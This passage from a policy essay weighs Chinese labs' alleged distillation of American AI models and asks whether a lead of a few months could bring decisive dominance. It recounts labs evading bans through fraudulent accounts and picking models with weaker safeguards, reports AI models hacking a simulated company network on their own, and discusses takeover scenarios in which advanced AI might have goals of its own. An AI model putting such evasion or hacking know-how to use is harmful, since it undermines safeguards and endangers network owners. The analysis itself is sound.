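| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

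In two weeks DeepSeek had about 80 times as many exchanges with Claude as in the whole campaign Anthropic described in February. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and not every exchange became training data. Anthropic said DeepSeek and Moonshot had also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It said Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If Anthropic is right, some customers who were impressed by Moonshot's Kimi were judging Claude. Tests that run a model's published weights avoid this problem.

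Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's records, and Anthropic wants tighter restrictions on the companies it accuses, but its claims are unusually detailed. It says that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and that other American companies saw some of the same activity. The best independent support comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

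It is fairly clear that Chinese laboratories distil American models on a large scale, but people who know the subject disagree about how much the laboratories gain from it. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

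### The Chinese replies

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, Global Times, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the US government used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The article's complaint that the agencies gave no evidence is largely fair, since they published lists of models and skills without the supporting records.

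A week later People's Daily made the same argument more sharply, under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which the newspaper often uses for commentary on foreign policy. It wrote that Americans see distillation as standard practice when American companies do it and as an attack when Chinese companies do. It called this "naked double standards", according to AsiaOne's *AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says* (2026), and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly under the guise of fighting distillation.

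The charge is fair against people who treat distillation itself as theft. In early 2025 Geopolitechs quoted an intellectual property lawyer who doubted that training on a model's outputs, without its weights or code, would count as copying under copyright law. But DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows anyone to distil it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is also not standard industry practice, and the commentary, as reported, did not address it.

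*US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, by Xiao Qian, vice-dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, was published on the day of the White House memorandum. Xiao wrote that the legal status of distillation was ambiguous and that American firms had used similar methods among themselves, but she avoided the question of who had done what. She was more concerned about the consequences of treating distillation as a security threat. She argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were becoming gatekeepers who decide which countries may use advanced AI and on what terms, and that poorer countries would have fewer choices.

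Xiao argues more carefully than the ministry, but she assumes that gatekeeping can work. She expected that if countries kept using controls to raise barriers, the leading systems would strengthen their position while others faced growing constraints. The engineer who answered Amodei had denied this. Zhong Sheng's accusation also implies that gatekeeping can work, because stopping distillation would bring the United States closer to a monopoly only if Chinese companies depended on distillation.

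### Whether R1 needed American outputs

The engineer answered that DeepSeek could have reached R1-Zero's level without any data from OpenAI. The R1 paper supports him, because R1-Zero had no examples of reasoning to imitate. OpenAI also showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied the full reasoning.

DeepSeek might still have benefited from OpenAI's models through V3's base model, from which R1-Zero started. People suspected this because V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. In a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, published in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek said that the base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. It said that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not added such material on purpose. By the time DeepSeek collected its data, so much of ChatGPT's writing was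 on the web that any developer who collected web pages would have picked some up.

DeepSeek also tested R1-Zero's method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI showed o1. The base model could not have been trained on o1's answers, yet after DeepSeek's training it did better than GPT-4o at competition mathematics. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he could not be completely sure that R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI examples. But he thought other laboratories' results had made it fairly clear that reinforcement learning could reach very high performance without them.

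So the engineer was probably right about R1-Zero, but R1 itself is harder to judge. DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of worked examples before its reinforcement learning. According to the original paper, DeepSeek gathered these partly from R1-Zero's answers and partly by prompting models to write detailed solutions, but the paper didn't name the models. During peer review, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

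We can also infer little from the claim about the models of 2026. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program could check. Anthropic says the recent campaigns targeted long programming jobs and the use of software tools. A program can check whether the final code works, but a model that rarely finishes such a job gets few rewards to learn from. Recordings of Claude doing the job well would help such a model a great deal.

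### Why the dispute cuts both ways

Supporters of the export controls like the charge of distillation because it explains away Chinese progress. Anthropic wrote that people wrongly took Chinese laboratories' rapid progress as evidence against the controls, when that progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. But this explanation also supports much of the Chinese prediction. If competitors can use a model on sale to build a similar one, an American company can't sell its best models and keep their capabilities to itself for long.

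Distillation has a built-in delay, however, because a follower cannot start copying a model until it can use it. Suppose an American company keeps a new model in-house for four months before selling it, and a follower then needs five weeks to collect answers and finish training. The follower will be just over five months behind on whatever it copied. Better engineering could shorten the five weeks but not the four months, which the American company controls. A follower that relied on copying alone would therefore always be behind.

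In practice, followers do more than copy, and a student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. It can learn programming from one American model and mathematics from another, and the security agencies say that Chinese companies try to copy the best features of each. It can also improve through practice, using a teacher model to grade its attempts, since checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek found distillation economical and effective, but thought that going beyond the existing limits of intelligence might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. By that reasoning, a laboratory that wants to overtake the leader needs a lot of computing power of its own.

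If distillation hardly matters, the export controls look weaker and the Chinese laboratories look stronger. Cutting off the laboratories' access to the leading models would do little to slow them. They would also have shown that they can make progress without learning from a leader, as they would have to if they ever got ahead.

The truth is probably in between, because distillation helps more with some parts of training than with others. The security agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted "billions of tokens". V3's main training run used 14.8 trillion, so even 100 billion would be less than 1% of the total. Distillation therefore cannot replace the expensive first stage of training, but it can supply the high-quality examples that a model needs later, which Liang said DeepSeek was short of. If American companies cut off Chinese laboratories completely, the laboratories would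 have to pay more people to write such examples and would fall further behind for a while, but they would not have to stop.

GLM-5.3 gives some idea of what followers can do with older models. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which the general public could not use. It says Zhipu instead wrote its own hacking challenges from public collections of software flaws and recorded how another American company's best model solved them, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to mark the answers. Anthropic did not name the other model, so it is hard to know how far GLM-5.3 surpassed the models used to train it.

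### Why paid access is hard to close

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Chinese laboratories reach it through resellers known as transfer stations, which send their requests through many accounts so that Anthropic cannot easily see who sent them. One such network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

Uren (2026) writes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China, as well as the laboratories, buy access to American models from resellers. They often pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. The resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free trial credits in bulk and sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese developers. The trade would therefore continue even if every laboratory stopped opening its own accounts, and the laboratories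 could still buy the records.

In June 2026, Washington took the much more drastic step of putting export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Uren thinks this probably prevented distillation, but only because it prevented almost everyone from using the models. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Few American companies would accept such a ban for long, since they need the revenue to pay for their computing power.

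Narrower defences can protect particular skills. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking ability but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Opus 4.6 and the other company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. A follower can always go to the least protected good model, so one careful company gains little unless its competitors are careful too. The security agencies want American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Altered answers would make the copies worse, but honest customers suspected by mistake would also get wrong or poorer answers.

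The government could also punish the companies. More than 100 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, were due to go on a trade blacklist in June 2026, but the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, Uren reported. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that measures against distillation also address access to advanced chips. That may be more practical than policing accounts, because chips are harder to hide and a laboratory needs their computing power to turn millions of recorded answers into a better model.

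### Whether Chinese laboratories will keep releasing weights

Chinese companies decide for themselves whether to publish their models' weights. Liang promised in his 2024 interview that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models, and it has since released the weights of V3, R1 and V4. He repeated the promise in the leaked talk of May 2026. In the text that 李 and 温 summarised, he said that open source was DeepSeek's original intention, whereas Zhipu's open sourcing felt rather forced.

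Liang also had a commercial argument. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and sell access to the model, which ought to drive down the price DeepSeek can charge. But he thinks outsiders run the model much less efficiently. Suppose it costs DeepSeek 1 yuan to handle some amount of text and costs another company 20. DeepSeek can charge 6 yuan, six times its cost, and the other company can't undercut it without losing money. If DeepSeek charged 100, the other company could charge 50 and take its customers. Open weights therefore cost DeepSeek nothing as long as its prices stay below its competitors' costs.

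The twentyfold difference was only Liang's illustration, and a large cloud company could probably narrow it considerably. If a competitor's costs were 4 yuan, it could undercut DeepSeek even at a price of 6. The argument also depends on DeepSeek keeping an advantage in running its models that others don't get by downloading the weights. DeepSeek could then remain open partly because some of its know-how is harder to copy.

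Some of his staff have stronger motives. In September 2026 the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu wrote on WeChat that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep AI open and affordable. He compared Anthropic controlling AGI to Nazi Germany getting nuclear technology before the Allies, a comparison he admitted was extreme. *Ingeniero de DeepSeek advierte sobre el peligro del monopolio de la IA* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet RT en Español relayed the South China Morning Post, reports that Liu said he had stayed at DeepSeek because he believed in making AI available to everyone. If many of his colleagues feel the same way, closing the models could drive staff away, which Liang considered DeepSeek's greatest risk.

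Harry Shum, a former head of AI at Microsoft, had a more cynical theory that a company's openness depends on its rank. Li Hang, who agreed, told the Beijing panel in 2024 that the best company will certainly not open its models, and the second-best won't either if it wants to compete for first place. The third and fourth, he said, may do so to gain an advantage. According to Bit Wise, Li's examples at the time were OpenAI and Anthropic as closed companies and Meta and Amazon as open ones.

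Under both Shum's rule and Liang's promise, DeepSeek will publish its models while it is behind. They differ only on what it will do if it takes the lead, which it has never done. Moonshot has come closer to testing Shum's rule. When K3.1 Pro came out in October 2026, the only model that scored higher on Artificial Analysis's main index was one of Anthropic's, which made Moonshot the second-best company by that measure. Shum thought a company in that position would not publish its weights, but Moonshot did. It may have wanted users and attention more than to protect a position it soon lost.

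Some Chinese companies show signs of moving towards closed models. Alibaba built its reputation on open Qwen models but kept Qwen 3.6 Max closed. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. A delay that short hardly matters, but Moonshot could lengthen it without announcing that it was abandoning open source. Profit would be a good reason to do so. Liang's arithmetic holds only for a company that accepts modest margins, and a company with the world's best model could charge much more.

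American restrictions could reduce the benefits of openness. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published a notice that bars federal civilian agencies from buying products or services from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and orders agencies to remove any they already have. China's Commerce Ministry called the ban discriminatory and demanded its withdrawal, according to China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026). The ban deprives DeepSeek of some possible customers and may deter government contractors. It does not stop other Americans from downloading the weights, or DeepSeek from learning from American models.

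A wider ban would meet resistance in the United States. Chen and Li reported that nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the government not to cut off Chinese open models, because losing them would make the start-ups less competitive. Beijing might also restrict the release of Chinese models abroad, as Rebecca Arcesati mentioned. Either restriction would hurt the start-ups, and developers in countries such as India and Brazil, more than the large American laboratories, which would lose little because they have better models of their own. Countries such as India and Brazil can stay within a few months of the frontier only while someone near it keeps giving models away.

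## Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

Even if Chinese laboratories can stay a few months behind the American leaders indefinitely, the first country to reach AGI could gain lasting dominance if a few months were enough time to secure it. Many people who cite DeepSeek conclude that being first cannot give a country lasting dominance, but that follows only if the leader would need more time than its lead provides.

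### The missing premise

Let L be the time between the leader gaining a capability and its rivals either matching it or finding a defence against it. Let T be the time the leader needs to use that capability to reach a position that its rivals cannot later undo. The full argument is then:

1. Rivals match or neutralise each new capability within L months.
2. The leader needs at least T months to turn a capability into lasting dominance.
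3. T is greater than L.
4. So no capability gives the leader lasting dominance.

The logic is sound, but R1, V4 and Kimi K3 are evidence only about L, the length of the lead. We can't infer T, the time a government would need to disarm a rival or outgrow its economy, from a model's training cost and test scores. Someone could accept that L is three months and still believe that T is three weeks.

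Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, comes close to stating the missing premise. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, opposes the idea that governments should drop safety rules to win the AI race. That idea depends on what Abiri calls the durable lead assumption, that a burst of speed can open a long-lasting technological gap. People who hold it expect the gap to last because data centres are expensive, advanced chips are controlled and customers are reluctant to switch platforms. Abiri answers that on one popular ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in 13 months. Abiri concludes that countries that race are accepting permanent risks in return for temporary benefits.

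But Abiri concedes that the bargain might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. He mostly answers that racing without safeguards makes every country less safe, which may well be true but doesn't tell us how large T is. Abiri even mentions the "potentially irreversible advantage" of being first to deploy AGI weapons. If that advantage exists, a lead could be decisive even if it didn't last.

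The people who worry about dominance haven't shown that T is short, either. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect AI to surpass people at nearly every kind of mental work, possibly within a few years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to build the means to halt AI development. Yet they treat keeping a lead in AI and turning it into a decisive advantage as separate challenges. They leave open how capable the AI would have to be, how fast a country could act, and whether its rivals could retaliate. They also doubt that the country would stay in charge, because very advanced AI may have goals of its own.

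The premise that T is longer than L also has to hold for every major advance. If the lag is always eight months and the leader makes a major advance every four, the leader always has two advances that its rivals lack. The leader might also use one advance to make L longer, for example by sabotaging its rivals' data centres.

### If only the leader speeds up

How much progress an eight-month lead represents depends on how fast the leader is advancing. At today's pace, it represents eight months' worth. If AI starts doing most of the research at the leading laboratory and makes it ten times faster, while the follower continues as before, the leader will make 80 months' worth of progress at today's pace in the eight months the follower needs to reach the leader's old position.

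The table counts progress in months at today's pace, starting from the leader's position when its research speeds up:

| Calendar months since the speed-up | Leader's position | Follower's position | Gap in progress | Lag in calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 40 | −4 | 44 | 8 |
| 8 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 8 |
| 16 | 160 | 8 | 152 | 15.2 |

The last column shows the lag as evaluators usually report it, which is the age of the American model that the follower has just matched. This lag stays at eight months for the first eight months of the speed-up, because the follower is still matching levels the leader reached before its research got faster. Over the same period, the gap in progress grows tenfold. Anyone watching only the lag would notice the change too late for the warning to be of much use. Scores that directly compare the two countries' newest models would show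 the change sooner, provided the leader released its newest models.

This result depends on the assumption that only the leader's research speeds up. If the follower's research also became five times faster at the start, the gap after eight months would be 48 months' worth of progress. If it became ten times faster, the gap would stay at eight months' worth. It may be more likely that the follower gets the same tenfold speed-up eight months after the leader, once its own models are good enough. The gap would then stop growing at 80 months' worth of progress, and the follower would still reach each level eight months after the leader.

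A leader that sells its best models speeds up its followers, whose engineers can use those models for research and programming, even if they can only get access through resellers. A company that expected its newest model to make research much faster would therefore have a strong reason to keep it in-house for longer.

McGuire suggested in CFR's April 2026 discussion of V4 that the American lead might be growing for this reason, and pointed to the large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 over their predecessors. Those gains show that the frontier was moving quickly, but more chips or better data could also have caused them. McGuire's later remark that China was not falling further behind does not settle the matter either, because a speed-up that began in the spring might not yet have affected the lag by July.

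American models gained points on Epoch AI's index more than twice as fast after May 2026 as they had between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If Chinese developers had continued at their old pace, their lag on general tests would have grown noticeably by November. Instead, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when Moonshot published its weights. So far, whatever has made American laboratories faster seems to have made the best Chinese ones faster too. Distillation may be one reason, since a follower that learns from a better model gets some of the benefit of the research behind it.

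### How much a shortage of chips would limit the speed-up

A tenfold speed-up may need many more chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI systems raised total labour tenfold but the number of chips for experiments stayed the same, research would go only 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. A tenfold speed-up with the same chips would take about 66 times the original labour.

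AI researchers also need chips to run on. Under this formula, once AI does nearly all the research, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips does best by using 55% of them to run its AI researchers and 45% for experiments. If it had previously used all its chips for experiments, it would now need about 126 times as much labour to work ten times as fast. More efficient models could supply some of that labour by doing more work on each chip.

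This formula may still be too optimistic, since it lets extra labour make up for missing experiments without limit. At some point even brilliant researchers run out of things they can work out without a test. Economists often use a different formula for inputs that can only partly replace each other:

speed = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Labour, compute and speed all start at 1. The number ρ is negative, and the further it is below zero, the harder it is to replace experiments with thought. If compute stays at 1, even unlimited labour cannot push the speed above 0.45^(1/ρ):

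| ρ | Largest possible speed-up with the same chips |
|---|---|
| Almost 0 | Practically unlimited |
| −0.2 | 54-fold |
| −0.4 | 7.4-fold |
| −1 | 2.2-fold |

The right value for AI research is very uncertain, and a modest change in it determines whether a tenfold speed-up is possible. The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are also assumptions. The table does show that a leader with millions of AI researchers could still have to wait for experiments to finish.

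But a low ceiling would not necessarily help China. When labour is almost unlimited, speed in the second formula is proportional to compute. A laboratory working alone with a twentieth of the leader's chips would progress at 5% of the leader's speed, compared with 26% in Tadepalli's formula if both had equally good researchers. So a shortage of experiments would slow an intelligence explosion but make the American advantage in chips more important. China's best protection would again be to copy the leader's discoveries.

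### Liang's gradual singularity

Liang also expects AI to speed up AI research. In 华尔街见闻's edited text of his investor talk, he describes progress as a staircase that began with language models, followed by step-by-step reasoning and then, in 2026, agents that carry out tasks. He thinks the next step is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work as a person does. Such a model could do everything people can do, including developing its own next version.

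Liang told the investors that reaching that point, which many people call the singularity and imagine as a sudden break, would be gradual and might take quite a long time. He also said that progress could become non-linear once AI helps with the research. Both can be true, because something that grows by a steady percentage changes smoothly and still becomes enormous.

Gradual change would give followers more time to react, but a short lag could still be harmful. Suppose the pace of research doubles every year, without sudden jumps, and the follower goes through exactly the same stages as the leader, always eight months later. Today the follower would be behind by about six months of progress at the current pace, because research was slower during the past eight months. Three years from now, the same eight-month lag would amount to about 51 months of progress at today's pace.

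McGuire and Liang disagree less than they seem to, since both expect AI to make research faster. McGuire thinks this may already be lengthening the American lead, while Liang hopes to cut the lag to three months during the same period. The shortage of chips makes cutting the lag harder, and a follower would also do its research with weaker AI.

Liang was calm about arriving late. He said that DeepSeek would certainly build AGI if his team stayed together, and that other problems could delay it by six months or a year at most. That attitude is reasonable for a company, but a government that fears what a rival might do during that time has much less reason to be calm.

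### From the best model to national power

In the same CFR discussion, Michael Horowitz wrote that the most important contest is over adoption, and he thinks that comparing Chinese models with the American frontier misses the point. In his view, a country gets economic or military power from AI by using good-enough tools quickly and widely, and by changing how its organisations work. V4 suited this kind of contest because anyone could download it and DeepSeek charged at most a quarter of what its American competitors did.

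If Horowitz is right, T is probably measured in years. A country with a much better model would still have to fit it into its factories, ministries and armed forces, and its rivals would catch up before it had finished. Horowitz still expects the country that deploys AI fastest across its economy and government to shape the AI era. That country would have a lasting advantage, but it might not be the one that reaches AGI first.

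Alvin Graylin, who wrote the Asia Society essay, is a technology executive who spent 35 years building businesses in China. He attacks the idea of a decisive lead more directly. He argues that AGI would not be a "static superweapon", because AI changes continually and competitors can reproduce it. He sees no point at which one country suddenly becomes all-powerful, and he thinks any advantage based on software is temporary.

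Graylin's best evidence is how long the American military takes to adopt new AI models. Approving one for its most sensitive work can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that American officers planned recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If that is typical, an American lead of eight months at the frontier would be gone before the armed forces could use it. Graylin thinks Chinese agencies face much shorter delays, so the Chinese army could have newer AI in service even while American companies had better models.

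The Chinese army's interest in DeepSeek is consistent with this, since the officers and researchers in Cheung and Lau's study chose models that were already behind the frontier. But a procurement notice shows only that a unit wants to buy a tool, not that the tool works, that soldiers rely on it, or that it would help against an opponent with better AI. The military researchers' complaints about R1 and V3 suggest that much of this work was still experimental. Public notices also leave out secret programmes, where the army would be most likely to try using frontier AI.

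The evidence from both armies therefore supports Horowitz's view that a usable model can be worth more than a slightly better one. We can infer much less from it about a model that is better by several years' worth of progress. An army might reasonably wait a year to approve a modest improvement, but a government that believed it had a decisive weapon would probably approve it faster.

AI could also make its own adoption much faster. Liang thinks today's models already surpass people when given complete instructions and background, but cannot replace an employee because they do not learn the job. With continual learning, he said, a model could spend two months at a company, as a new employee does, and then take over the work. Companies would not have to reorganise around such a model. Barnett and Scher similarly raise the possibility that a country could gain a large economic advantage from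 AI workers that replace people directly, and perhaps turn that advantage into lasting control.

That could cut T from years to months in offices. It would do less to speed up the building of power stations, ships and missiles, although AI could help design them. The leader would also need enough chips to run all those workers, and chips are the United States' largest advantage.

### A sudden jump in hacking

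Hacking requires less adoption than most other uses of AI, because the attacker does not have to rebuild factories or retrain an army. It is therefore one of the areas where a new capability is most likely to matter immediately.

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The designers of AISI's earlier simulations had left a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy had no planted route, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and its makers had put the design through a security review. AISI spent five months building it and expected it to remain difficult for some time.

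The models had to plan and carry out a whole attack without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

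The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built some of their own tools, as human security researchers do. AISI had not seen models work this way in its simulations before. It said the results supported OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its highest rating for hacking risk, "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that rating by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

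The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automatic protections but no security team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it gave them no passwords. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking help in the public versions. However, the models had no internet access, and AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of their abilities.

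An outside test of GPT-6 Astra had less dramatic results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Its success rate on short tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws was 100%, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates were 100% and 94% in attacks on simulated networks, and 52% and 51% on tasks that involved avoiding detection.

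Sol did very well on short tasks but failed every time on Zero Energy, probably in part because small weaknesses compound over a long attack. If an attack has 30 steps and a model succeeds at each step 85% of the time, it completes the whole attack in less than 1% of its attempts (0.85³⁰). If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it completes 74% of them. Real models can retry steps and look for other routes, so the actual numbers will differ. But steady improvement on individual steps can still turn near-certain failure into regular success within a few months.

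GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, never succeeded, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested four months later in mid-November, always did. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Most estimates put Chinese models four to seven months behind in hacking. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so it is uncertain how a Chinese model would do, but one at about Sol's level would probably fail. A lag of a few months could therefore mean that one country has an important ability and the other lacks it entirely.

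Graylin draws a more reassuring lesson from the hacking models released earlier in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview at hacking and was available to the public, which he takes as proof that such advantages are very temporary. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which made Mythos Preview, are both American, so this doesn't show that the United States could not keep its lead over China. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is better evidence for his view, but it took five months, which may be a long time in a crisis.

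### Whether defenders can adapt in time

If the test results carried over to real networks, attacking 10,000 of them would cost about $1.7 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. A government could easily afford that and could run many of the attacks at once. Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle, because attacking thousands of networks without warning the victim means staying hidden in nearly all of them. Zero Energy did not test the ability to stay hidden, which barely improved in Irregular's results.

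Defenders can use AI too. In early November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the volunteers and companies who maintain Linux, the software that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. But he still expected attacks to rise sharply, because attackers could now exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a much larger scale.

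Horne's colleague Dave Chismon thinks attackers have the advantage for now, because they can use AI more freely than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported his view in September. By then, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but experts had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

The rise came soon afterwards, but frontier models were not the main cause. In late November the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using widely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. This illustrates Horowitz's point about good-enough models and supports the Chinese prediction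 that capabilities spread. It also shows how slowly many organisations repair known faults. A country could have AI as good as its rival's and still have many unrepaired systems, so catching up does not by itself end the danger.

The more the leader uses its head start for defence, the less advantage it keeps for attack. A government could first repair the software of its own power grid and banks, as Anthropic's selected partners repaired theirs with Mythos Preview. But much of the world runs the same software, so a published fix for Linux protects Chinese computers as well as American ones. To keep a flaw as a weapon, the government would have to hide it, which would leave its own companies exposed until someone else found it.

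### Retaliation

Hacking even thousands of companies would not give a country lasting dominance over a nuclear power. The victim could restore its systems, disconnect some from the internet, or strike back by other means. To dominate it for good, the attacker would have to remove its ability to retaliate.

Disarming a rival, like carrying out a long attack, is difficult because the chances of success at each step must be multiplied together. Suppose a nuclear power has 100 separate weapons or command systems, and an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each one. The chance of disabling all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the other 63% of cases at least one survives, and one missile could destroy a city. This calculation assumes that the systems fail independently. A flaw shared by all of them would make the attack much easier, which is a good reason for governments to build their command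 systems in different ways and to keep people in charge of them.

Graylin expects that even if AI helped the United States bring down China's infrastructure in a surprise attack, the response would be "swift and devastating for both sides". He also thinks the United States would have to use untested AI for such an attack, because waiting to test it would use up the lead. The country would then be risking its survival on software it does not fully understand.

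Graylin also notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He uses this to show that leads end, but it is better evidence about T. Four years is six times as long as an eight-month lead, and the United States did not turn it into lasting dominance. The comparison is imperfect because America had few bombs for much of that period and chose not to attack the Soviet Union. A leader with enough chips could also make many copies of its AI far more easily than America could build early nuclear weapons. Still, anyone who thinks eight months would be enough should be able to explain what the leader would do in that time that the United States could not do in four years.

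Any explanation of how a lead of a few months could be decisive would have to involve AI far beyond today's, perhaps AI that designs weapons or defences nobody has thought of yet. AI-accelerated research therefore matters more to the argument than any current hacking test. If the leader could make many years of progress in eight months, it might find a way to track every submarine or stop every missile. Even then, it would have to build, test and deploy the equipment without its rival noticing. All of this is possible, but no evidence from 2025 or 2026 comes close to demonstrating it.

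A lead can also be dangerous without being decisive, because rivals act on what they fear the leader will soon be able to do and may not wait to see whether it can. Rong and Hu already feared a surprise strike with AGI, and Abiri warns that even a rumour that one country is months from AGI could destabilise relations between the great powers. The weaker side might attack data centres while it still could.

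Some strategists hope this threat would keep everyone cautious, as Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Barnett and Scher think it could work only while countries can see one another's AI projects and are able to sabotage them. Both conditions probably hold now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but Barnett and Scher warn that this may change.
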